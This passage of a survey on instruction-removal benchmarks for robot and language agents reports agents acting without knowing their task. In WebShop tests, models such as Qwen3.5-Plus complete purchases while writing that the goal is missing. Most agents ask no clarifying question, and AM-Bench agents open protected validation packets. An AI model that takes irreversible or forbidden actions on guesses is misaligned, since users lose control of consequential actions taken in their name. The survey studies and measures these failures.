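Fang and colleagues made this test into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO's scenes. They counted how often each model completed the new task and how often it completed the old one.

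| Model | Completed the instructed task (%) | Completed the scene's original task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The models often carried out the old task instead of the instructed one, which poor motor skill can't explain. It could explain the low scores, since many targets had only been in the background during training and some were entirely new. Fang and colleagues also removed the old target from 15 of the scenes while keeping the new instructions, and average success doubled from 20% to 40%. The models were therefore capable of more than the first test suggested, and the familiar object had been distracting them from the new tasks.

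### Why the suite matters

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* explains these differences by how much information the instruction adds to what the scene already shows. In September 2026 it reported 21,350 episodes in which the researchers swapped OpenVLA-OFT's instructions and degraded them step by step.

On Goal, where one scene supports ten tasks, the model completed the swapped task 97% of the time. Its success rate was 74% when the instruction contained only the content words and 67% when some words were dropped at random. With gibberish or an empty string, the model carried out one default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded only when that was the assigned task. Its success rate was then 10 to 13%, close to the 10% expected from always doing the same one of ten equally common tasks.

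On Object, where the arrangement of objects predicts the task, the same kind of model completed the scene's own task in at least 97% of the swapped episodes and the instructed task in at most 1%. A single model trained on all four suites showed the same contrast, so training a separate model for each suite didn't cause it.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the idea mathematically. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, has an upper limit:

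I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If each scene has only one task, it is zero, and a model can learn everything in the training data without reading the instruction.

Lian and colleagues go further and argue that this prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. The researchers painted a coloured square on every Goal training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the image identified the task and H(ℓ | v) was zero. The trained model still obeyed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares, and it had not learned to use the square. The researchers' explanation is that the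 model did not need a second cue because it could already predict the actions from the instruction.

A model can ignore a redundant instruction, but it won't necessarily do so. π0.5 behaved differently from OpenVLA-OFT on the same Object episodes, completing the instructed task in 28% of them, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. The evidence for the general rule is a pattern across three suites, and the one deliberate attempt to produce the effect failed.

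A designer can make the instruction necessary by adding plausible alternatives to the scene. *CAST* (2025) reports that with distractors present, a standard robot model often wavered between two actions, such as placing an object in a pot or on a cloth. A model trained with additional instructions for the same scenes succeeded twice as often.

### When the instruction overrides vision

Removing or swapping an instruction shows whether a robot follows the scene too closely. It can't reveal the opposite fault, the instruction shortcut, in which a model goes to the requested object's old position. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported this shortcut in π0, π0.5 and a related model.

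A robot with this fault appears to follow instructions in LIBERO-Goal. It fails without an instruction and changes its behaviour when the instruction changes, but it may only be matching the words "wine bottle" to a remembered position. OpenVLA-OFT's 97% on swapped Goal tasks shows that the instruction controls which task it attempts. A designer would also have to move the object to show that the model finds it by sight. The same fault may explain some of the Object episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task, since it could have gone to where the requested object used to be and found something else there.

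Before robot training, the image-and-text model underlying both π0 and π0.5 attended to a named object even after someone moved it. π0.5 kept this ability, but π0 lost it. In the original scenes, where nothing had moved, the direct route from the instruction to the movement was almost unnecessary, since π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes after the researchers blocked that route.

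Their correction, pathway-separated guidance, needs no retraining. As the model generates a movement, it also computes what the movement would be with each route blocked. The difference that blocking makes is the route's effect:

corrected movement = v + a × (effect of the route through the image) − b × (effect of the direct route)

Here v is the model's normal prediction, and a and b set the strength of the correction. When objects were moved, the correction raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate at which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Strengthening the whole instruction would have amplified both effects, including the harmful one.

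### Language agents with no task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested five language models in three text-based environments. ALFWorld has household chores, ScienceWorld has school science experiments, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

The task description was replaced with "xxxx" in 400 situations taken from the middle of recorded runs. The agent still saw its earlier actions, the current observation and, where the environment provided one, the list of possible actions. The prompt included an instruction to write out its thinking and then either act or ask the user a question. Each model responded ten times to each situation. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model acted.

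| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol acted more often in states that suggested a specific next step than in states where it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. For example, when an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In ALFWorld, the model acted in 99.7% of responses in the first kind of state and 28.9% in the second. The rates were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, and 100% and 89.2% in WebShop.

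Some models wrote that information was missing but continued anyway. In 920 of its 960 WebShop actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote that the requirements were missing, and a judging model classified all 920 as depending on those requirements. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal had not been stated. It had just clicked "grey" on a page selling curtains, treated that click as evidence that the user wanted grey, and bought them. GPT-5.6-Sol seldom mentioned missing information, but it typically wrote only about 100 characters.

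Acting without a task can be reasonable. The earlier actions came from runs with a real task, so they reveal information about it. For example, someone holding a phone in front of a safe probably means to put it inside. Some actions, such as looking around, are also useful for almost any goal. The percentages don't show how often the agent guessed the goal correctly. Acting is hardest to defend in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and asking first would have taken one message.

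Liu and colleagues also ran whole episodes with damaged but partly readable instructions. The agents could ask for the missing requirement, but in 82% of 2,250 episodes they asked nothing. In ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84% with the full instructions to 52% with the damaged ones. In ALFWorld, its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, because damaged instructions such as "kettle shelf" still contained most of what the agent needed.

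### How training weakens the effect of the task

Liu and colleagues suspected that ordinary training teaches this behaviour. A model trained to copy recorded actions can predict a purchase by checking the product against the task, or from the fact that a purchase usually follows once all the options are selected, and the training rewards both methods equally.

Liu and colleagues trained seven openly available models on recorded runs with complete task descriptions. During training, the models' attention to the words of the task generally declined, while their attention to the current observation rose. This only suggests that the models relied less on the task description, because a model can pass information about the task along through later words, as the researchers acknowledge.

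A more direct test replaced the task with another complete and feasible one that made the originally recorded action wrong, and left everything else unchanged. For example, the recorded action might select blue when the new task is to select red. The test measured how often the model still produced the recorded action across 458 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Environment | Before training (%) | After 20 steps (%) | After 800 steps (%) |
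|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 0.6 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | WebShop | 7.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 2.6 | 11.1 | 42.9 |
| Ministral-8B | ALFWorld | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 |

The rate of repeating the recorded action rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The figures before training may exaggerate the change, because a response without a readable action counts as not repeating the recorded one, and untrained models may produce more of those responses. The rise between steps 20 and 800 is better evidence. Most models still avoided the wrong action in a large majority of cases, so training weakened the effect of the task without eliminating it.

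Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began with a restatement of the task, but its rate of wrong repeated actions still rose. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### A training penalty for ignoring the task

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose adds a penalty to ordinary training:

1. Take a recorded response and measure how hard it is for the model to predict, given the original task. The measure is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. Call it L(original).
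2. Replace the task with a similar one from the training set, keep everything else, and measure the same response again. Call this L(replacement).
3. Compute the ratio ρ = L(replacement) / L(original). A high ratio means that the response fits the original task much better than the replacement.
4. Compare ρ with its value before training, ρ₀, and add a penalty if it has fallen.

The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus 0.3 times the average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ).

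Suppose L(original) is 1.0 and L(replacement) is 1.5 at the start, so ρ₀ is 1.5. After some training, the model predicts the response much better, and the values fall to 0.20 and 0.24. The ratio is now 1.2, so the task matters less than it did, and the penalty is log 1.5 − log 1.2, or about 0.22. If L(replacement) had fallen only to 0.30, the ratio would still be 1.5 and there would be no penalty.

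On types of task or product not seen in training, the penalty raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced how often Qwen3-8B repeated actions that were no longer correct for the new task.

Qwen3-8B improved most clearly in ScienceWorld, where its success rate rose from 25.4% to 32.3% and the three training runs gave similar results. Its gains of about 4 points in ALFWorld and WebShop are less certain because the runs varied more. When the replacement tasks were chosen at random, success in ScienceWorld was 24.7%, no better than without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unrelated task already makes the response unlikely, which leaves little to learn.

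Similar tasks also have a drawback, because two chores may begin with the same sensible step, such as walking to the counter. The penalty would still discourage the model from assigning that step the same probability under both. The remedy has been tried only on fairly small models, so it's unclear whether it would make a model like GPT-5.6-Sol stop and ask.

### Whether strange instructions are a fair test

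Elazar and colleagues' objection to blank premises applies equally to an empty instruction, a row of placeholders or "xxxx", but it matters only when the score falls. It can't explain how OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 98.2% of Object episodes with no instruction.

There is good evidence that changing the instruction can disrupt a trained agent. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, tested robot models whose instructions combine words with pictures of objects. They kept the pictures but made the words useless in three ways. On the easiest level, one model's score fell from 82.7% to 56.7% with random words, 50.8% with random characters and 36.3% with the words masked. All three changes removed the useful text, so the differences between the lower scores must come from what replaced it. Random text might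 have preserved a clue, such as the position of the pictures in the sentence, or masking might have been more disruptive.

π0's results show the same problem. On the Object suite, it succeeded 41.2% of the time with a blank instruction but only 13.6% when Zhan and colleagues masked each word with a probability of 80%. The masked instructions contained more information than the blank ones, so missing information can't explain the lower score.

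Zhan and colleagues' remedy provides a further check, though they did not present it as one. It amplifies the difference between the model's output with the instruction and its output with a blank one. When the instruction is blank, that difference is zero and the amplification has no effect. Yet π0 with this remedy succeeded on 95.4% of Object tasks with blank instructions, so the improvement must come from a change in training, most likely practice with blank instructions. π0's earlier 41.2%, and its 43.4% with "do something", therefore probably understate how much of the Object suite can be solved without the instruction.

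Zhan and colleagues count this improvement as greater robustness, which is an odd interpretation. A robot that completes the intended task when told to "do something" has inferred the task from the scene, which is a shortcut in a test of instruction following.

Several designs avoid the objection or reduce it:

- Retraining without the instruction makes its absence familiar. Lian and colleagues did this with another robot model, which scored 99.6% on Object, 90.2% on Spatial, 86.0% on Long and 9.8% on Goal.
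- Swapping in another task uses an ordinary sentence. In LIBERO-Goal, the model has seen both the sentence and the scene in training, and has seen them together. In LIBERO-Object, both are familiar but the combination is new, and some LIBERO-CF tasks involve objects that the model has never handled.
- Exchanging "left" and "right" also produces ordinary sentences, although the new directions may describe an impossible route.
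- Liu and colleagues' replacement tasks are complete and feasible, and the researchers checked that the recorded action really was wrong for each new task.

The "xxxx" test uses a strange input, but the objection is weaker there because the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to ask a question, and an unreadable task is a good reason to ask one.

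## Methods for removing information from a task instruction

Replacing a whole instruction with "xxxx" tests whether an agent notices that it has no task. Benchmark designers more often want to remove only one or two facts, which the agent must then find, infer or ask for. They have to decide which content to remove, how much of it to remove, and how to word what remains.

### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

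In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for removing information from complete instructions. They began with 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, and noted which kinds of missing information made agents fail. They settled on four kinds: goal, constraint, input and context. The original toast instruction is too short to contain all four, so suppose the speaker instead says, "Put the toast on the blue plate in the dining room without moving the cutlery. Only one of us is eating."

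| Type | What it tells the agent | Example | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the finished result should be | "Put the toast on the blue plate" | The robot knows about the toast and the plate, but not what to do with them. |
| Constraint | Rules and limits for doing the work | "without moving the cutlery" | The robot may push the knife aside to make room. |
| Input | Which things to use and where they are | "blue" | The robot has to work out which plate the speaker means. |
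| Context | Background for interpreting the rest | "Only one of us is eating" | The robot may wonder why only one place is laid. |

The categories overlap. "Blue" is an input because it identifies an object, but it could also be a constraint, since Pu and colleagues count criteria for selecting items as constraints. A borderline label does little harm because the labels mainly help designers vary what they remove.

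It matters whether the remaining text still supplies the removed fact. In one example from Pu and colleagues, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then create a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The altered instruction omits the calculation, and the agent is supposed to ask what to calculate, but the file names and column headings make the answer fairly obvious.

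Agents can also supply missing context themselves. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks that had lost some context, compared with between 37% and 42% of those that had lost part of the goal, a constraint or an input. Only 12 tasks had lost context, so the 91.7% figure is uncertain, but the gap is large.

### Deletion, vague wording and generic wording

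Pu and colleagues' procedure can reword an instruction in three ways. Applied to the word "blue" in the original toast instruction, they might give:

- Deletion: "Put the toast on the plate in the dining room."
- Vague wording: "Put the toast on a particular plate in the dining room."
- Generic wording: "Put the toast on a suitable plate in the dining room."

These sentences differ in meaning. After deletion, the robot may assume that there is only one plate or that the right one is obvious. "A particular plate" implies that the speaker has one in mind, which gives the robot a reason to ask. "A suitable plate" arguably leaves the choice to the robot. The white plate would then be a reasonable answer, but the scorer would mark it wrong.

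One of their spreadsheet tasks shows how unevenly these methods can remove information. The complete instruction requires sky-blue headers, with an exact colour code, and horizontally centred values. After deletion, the agent must change the headers to an unstated colour and make sure that all values "are in their cells", which is true of any spreadsheet. With vague wording, the headers must be "a specific shade of blue" and the values centred, so most of the information survives. With generic wording, the agent must choose "an appropriate color" and align the values "suitably". A language model writes these versions, and a designer who doesn't read them could easily mistake the vague one for a thorough removal.

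### How much to remove

Removing more information makes the gap harder to fill by guessing, but it can also leave a different, complete task. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information at a time. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, used a finer scale. Their benchmark has 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of a project. They wrote one explicit instruction for each task by hand, then mechanically replaced phrases with less precise ones. They used four levels of clarity for the action and four for the target, and made the setting either contained or shared with other users. This gave 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, all with the same environment and correct action.

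Making the target vague reduced agents' accuracy much more than making the action vague. In the runs where agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time with the most precise target, but only 8.6% with the vaguest. As the action became vaguer, the rate fell from 50.9% to 29.4%. Similarly, a robot holding toast can probably work out what to do with it if it knows which plate the speaker means, but knowing that the toast belongs on a plate doesn't tell it which one.

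Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the pattern was different for the action. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked questions in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level and 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees several possible branches can ask which one to delete, but has nothing specific to ask about when the request is very vague. Designers who want to test whether agents ask questions should therefore remove a definite fact, such as the plate's colour, and leave enough of the task for the agent to notice that the fact is missing.

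### The LHAW procedure

Pu and colleagues' procedure is called LHAW, short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows. It has four steps:

1. A language model divides the complete instruction into short segments and labels each one as goal, constraint, input or context. The designers can also give the model the record of a successful run, so that it can check whether the agent used each segment.
2. The model scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task would go with a wrong value, and guessability is how easily an agent could recover the right one.
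3. The model rewrites the instruction without the chosen segments, removing every mention of them and keeping the grammar natural. It also writes down the questions that a good agent should ask.
4. An agent attempts each rewritten task several times, usually three, and the results determine how the designers classify it.

The scores from step 2 give each segment a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

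In the payroll task, using the wrong attendance file would ruin the result, so the file's name has a criticality of 1. An agent could find the name by listing the folder's contents, so its guessability is 0.5 and its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The name of an output file that the agent must create has a priority of 1, because the agent can't discover it anywhere.

This ranking is useful for testing whether an agent asks for a missing fact, since the agent should be unable to get the fact any other way. It is less useful for the toast task, whose designers want the robot to recover the colour from the laid place. The formula gives "blue" a lower priority when the scene contains a clear clue, because it doesn't distinguish a clue the robot is meant to use from a leak.

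### Four outcomes of the trials

The scores are a model's estimates, so the trials serve as a check on them. Each run ends with a record of which intermediate checks it passed, called its terminal state. Suppose an agent attempts a rewritten task n times, succeeds c times and reaches k different terminal states. The formal definitions are:

| Class | Successes | Terminal states | Intended meaning |
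|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | c = 0 | Any number | The agent can't succeed without the missing information. |
| Divergent | c > 0 | k > 1 | The results vary from run to run. |
| Benign | c > 0 | k = 1 | The agent reliably infers what is missing. |
| New task | c = 0 | k = 1 | The shorter instruction describes a different but complete task. |

The definitions of "outcome-critical" and "new task" overlap, since three runs that fail in the same way satisfy both. To separate them, a judging model reads the shortened instruction and the agent's final responses. It labels the variant a new task only if every run reached the same answer and that answer completes the task as now written. For example, if the original instruction asked for all users aged 18 to 34 and the shortened one omits the age range, an agent that lists all users has followed the new instruction and should not be scored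 as failing.

The judge can miss a new task when the instruction permits many answers. Suppose three runs of the spreadsheet task give the headers three different colours. Each run follows the shortened instruction, but the answers differ, so the judge's rule would still class the variant as outcome-critical. The variant is a poor test of whether an agent can follow the instruction as written, though it may still be useful for testing whether the agent asks about the colour.

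For TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues deleted one or two segments at a time from 13 tasks and obtained 233 candidates. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The 146 probably include some false positives, because 4 of the 13 tasks were ones that no reference model had fully completed, even with complete instructions. Models could fail every variant of those tasks regardless of which segments were deleted. The published sample has the same weakness, since models succeeded only 45 to 63% of the time on the original tasks behind its 40 outcome-critical variants.

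Vague wording produced 173 outcome-critical variants out of 229, more than deletion did, and generic wording produced 151 out of 233. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" can lead an agent to make a confident but wrong assumption, while a missing phrase may be easier to notice and ask about. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't show that agents noticed the deletions more often.

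### Results on MCP-Atlas

On MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues measured how often a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user about the missing details. The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's results in percent.

| Instruction | Without asking | Able to ask | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| One segment removed | 60.5 | 73.7 | 13.2 |
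| Two segments removed | 38.7 | 80.6 | 41.9 |

Removing a second segment lowered the score further. Asking questions also helped more, presumably because there was more to find out. With questions allowed, the model did better on tasks missing two segments than on tasks missing one. The two rows cover different sets of tasks (38 and 62), so this doesn't mean that removing more information makes a task easier.

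The size of these drops is weak evidence of how often missing information matters in ordinary work. Pu and colleagues generated 666 variants and chose 100, aiming for 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Without asking, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the outcome-critical variants, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones. The drop would have been about 10 points if every variant had been benign, and 86 if every variant had been outcome-critical.

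The 100% baseline also results from selection, since the study kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky. Running the models again with the complete instructions would show how much of the drop comes from the missing text.

### What three failures can establish

An agent with a true success rate of p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If an agent can recover the missing fact and succeed 30% of the time, it still fails three times in a row with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. Out of 100 such variants, about 34 would look as if the missing information was indispensable.

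| True success rate | Fails all 3 runs | Fails all 10 runs | Fails all 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.03 | Below 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs rule out only success rates above 63%, and ten failures in ten runs rule out rates above 26%. The benign class has the same problem, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding in all three runs.

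Requiring zero successes can also reject a good removal. Suppose the designers remove "blue" without leaving any leak, and the robot must pick one of four colours at random. It will succeed at least once in three runs with probability 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, and the variant will then usually count as divergent. The requirement works better for facts that an agent has almost no chance of guessing, such as a file name, than for a choice among a few options. For the plates, the designers should compare the success rate with the 25% expected from guessing.

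Researchers who want to know the average success rate across 100 variants can get a reasonable estimate from three runs of each, or 300 results in total. They need many more runs per variant to decide which individual variants to keep. They should also rerun the variants they keep, because some of those selected for their failures will have failed by bad luck.

More runs do not help if the test agent is too weak to use a leak. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking for the missing details, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Sonnet may have found the details in the code, remembered the original repair or guessed well. It was also better at these tasks with the complete instructions, solving 96% while GPT-5.2 solved 72%. So GPT-5.2's failures reflected its own limits as well as the missing information.

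Designers should therefore test removals with the strongest agent available and repeat the test when a better one appears. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) test as they edit, making each instruction more abstract until Claude Opus 4.7 can no longer solve the task from the instruction alone. Pu and colleagues' models are already old, so a current model may solve some variants that none of those models solved.

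### AM-Bench

In *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared missing information with ambiguous information. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote one complete instruction and six incomplete ones for each task. In the incomplete instructions, the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Their "context" includes what Pu and colleagues call inputs. They also edited descriptions of the agent's tools that would have revealed the information withheld from the instruction.

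They tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its input. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. They scored completion (whether the agent did the work) separately from compliance (whether it followed the constraints), and counted a run as a success only if it passed both. The scorer always used the complete original task, including constraints the agent had not seen.

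| Instruction | Completed (%) | Complied (%) | Succeeded (%) | Asked a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | Not given |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

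On average, completion fell by 57.2 points when the goal was missing or ambiguous. When the constraints were missing or ambiguous, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. A scorer that checked only completion would have detected little effect from removing a constraint, so it would need to check compliance separately.

Context affected completion less than the goal did, but runs with ambiguous context used an average of 181,100 tokens, compared with 106,900 for complete instructions. One likely reason is that agents searched through several possible data sources.

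Some of the information may have remained after the edits. One task requires a sales report based on an authoritative source. Without the context, the instruction no longer identified that source, but one tool was still called "task_read_primary_data", so an agent could choose the right source from the tool's name.

Deletion did more harm than ambiguity in all three categories, which seems to contradict Pu and colleagues' result for vague wording. One reason may be that nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. An agent that asked for a missing goal usually ended the run without finishing, which counted as a failure.

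Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions might have helped. They replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same model and harness's average result on the complete instruction. This raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%, above the 31.6% estimated for an ambiguous goal. The result supports Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents notice missing information more easily than ambiguity, at least for goals. For context and constraints, estimated success was still lower when the information was deleted than when it was ambiguous. These estimates are optimistic because a user's answer might not restore everything the agent needed.

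Treating an unanswered question as a failure also affects comparisons between agents. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other harnesses. NullClaw's average success rate was 19.9%, below the 22.2% of OpenAI's Codex, but with the substituted results it rose to 36.0%, above Codex's 29.6%. Removing information and then scoring only the finished work may therefore penalise the agents that respond most sensibly.

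### Scoring an agent against a rule it was never told

None of the 2,880 AM-Bench runs with missing constraints succeeded, but it's not clear that the agents did anything wrong. One task is to find meeting times and draft an invitation. The complete instruction forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints omits this rule and adds the sentence "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful," so an agent that opens the packet has followed the instruction it received. The tool that opens the packet also loses its warning and is instead described as a way to "get the complete validation packet for this task".

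This variant reverses a rule as well as removing it, so its results can't show how often agents break a rule merely because nobody mentioned it. A cleaner test would delete the prohibition, keep the tool's warning and add no encouragement. Huang and colleagues' separate scores are still informative about consequences. A user whose protected material must stay closed would want to know that agents open it, whoever is to blame.

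The question of fairness predates current agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small simulated environments that gave each agent a visible reward but scored it on a second measure, hidden from the agent, that represented what the designers wanted. The paper acknowledged that this could make some of the tests seem unfair.

The best argument for scoring unstated rules is that people rely on them constantly. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mean active projects or files that have no backup, and shouldn't have to say so. An agent that deletes them has misunderstood the request, but a benchmark that scored only stated rules would miss the error because the agent broke none of them.

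Anyone would expect the toast robot not to break the plate, but few would expect it to know that the cutlery must stay exactly where it is, unless the speaker had said so or something in the room made it clear. It is reasonable to hold an agent responsible for an undisclosed rule if a competent person would assume it, or if the agent can discover it before breaking it or ask and get an answer. AM-Bench's meeting task meets none of these conditions. The agent could learn that the packet was confidential by opening it, but opening it already broke the rule.

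Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tried to screen out arbitrary rules. Two experts reviewed each of their 205 scenarios and had to agree that an agent could discover the requirements without tricks, that the requirements reflected shared expectations, and that the conditions for passing were objective. At least one leading model also had to satisfy every requirement. This shows that the requirements could be met, although a single perfect run could be due to luck.

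The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's benchmark. During drafting, they had a model make scenarios harder until another model failed, and they kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it. The low score is therefore good evidence that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) goes further in making hidden requirements discoverable. In its main example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a way to retry payments. The request logs show that the timed-out payments usually went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't reveal it, but an agent can work it out from the logs. Human reviewers checked that each task contained enough evidence to determine every requirement and that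 no file directly stated the answer.

The TiGanEval benchmark also includes a control in which models receive the complete instruction. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. Poor programming ability can't explain a drop that large, since the same models did much better when they knew the requirements. But each task has five requirements, and an agent succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. An agent with an independent 80% chance of discovering each requirement would find all five only 33% of the time. The drop in success rate can therefore make agents look worse at finding evidence than they are.

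An agent's general instructions also affect what we can fairly expect of it. An agent told to do exactly what the user says, and nothing else, has a good reason to miss the double charge. Liu, Liu and colleagues told agents in one condition to treat the user's words as the complete specification, and in another to treat them as evidence and investigate the project. The second prompt raised scores by 16 to 34 points.

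A rule can be too narrow even when it is discoverable. Ji and colleagues admit that their scorer recognises only one safe action per task and may give no credit for a defensible alternative. In the kitchen example, a robot that can't tell which plate the speaker means might leave the toast on the counter and say that it's unsure. A scorer that checks only the blue plate would give that robot the same score as one that put the toast on the wrong plate.

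## Moving the removed information into the environment

When designers delete a fact from an instruction, they usually have to supply it somewhere else, or the task tests luck. For example, if they delete "blue" from a request for a blue plate, and nothing in the room shows which of four plates the speaker means, even a robot with perfect sight can only guess.

The guess rate makes this requirement precise. Let X be the instruction and E everything the agent could find out by looking around. A good removal makes G(X) low but keeps G(X, E), the guess rate for an agent that has seen everything, close to 100%. If the laid place always shows which plate is meant, the two values in the toast example are 25% and 100%. If the laid place marked the correct plate in only 60 of every 100 episodes, a perfect robot would still fail 40 times, and the designers would learn nothing about its sight from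 those failures. Designers therefore have to check both that an agent fails without looking and that looking gives it enough information to succeed.

### Watching a person work

An early design put the missing fact in a person's behaviour. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) contains 10,000 text-only episodes in which a robot watches a simulated person pursue a household goal and then receives a request that may be ambiguous. The robot has to work out what it needs to know from what the person has been doing, whereas in TEACh a person could type it out for the Follower.

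In one episode, a person takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and asks, "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" The candidate objects include a dry rag, a knife and a cooked burger. The right one is the knife, because the person is preparing fruit for bottling and has to slice it first, but the robot is never told this goal directly.

Wan and colleagues sorted the requests into four levels by what a listener would need to resolve them. The table shows success rates in percent. The simple rule is that people ask for the same kind of object they have just been handling. It was applied with a list of every object in the house, while the trained model had to search for objects.

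| Level | What settles the request | People with a full list of objects | People who had to search | Simple rule | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | 92 | 76 | 94.9 | 25.5 |
| 2 | The words and the person's goal | 80 | 52 | 28.1 | 10.4 |
| 3 | The words, the goal and how a speaker would choose her words | 36 | 20 | 12.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | Nothing available, so the robot would have to ask | 16 | 8 | 17.8 | 5.3 |

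Level 2 is the best test of the four. People with a full list of objects solved 80% of its requests, so the actions they had watched usually contained enough information. The simple rule solved only 28%, so the answer was usually not just another object like the last one.

Success at the two harder levels depends largely on luck. At Level 4, the simple rule did about as well as people, who had only 25 episodes per level and one attempt at each. Wan and colleagues intended Level 4 to require further information, and the environment can let a robot ask for it, but they did not enable that option when they tested people. At Level 3, information was missing by accident. The program that worded the requests was built on the assumption that the listener already knew the person's goal, so it sometimes left out words that a real listener would have needed.

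The trained model's scores are a poor measure of whether it could infer a goal. When Wan and colleagues also gave it an exact description of what the person wanted, it succeeded in only 22.0% of Level 1 and 15.7% of Level 2 episodes, so its main problem was carrying out requests. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) later approached the benchmark with a model that explicitly infers the person's intentions from her earlier actions.

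### Following a person through the house

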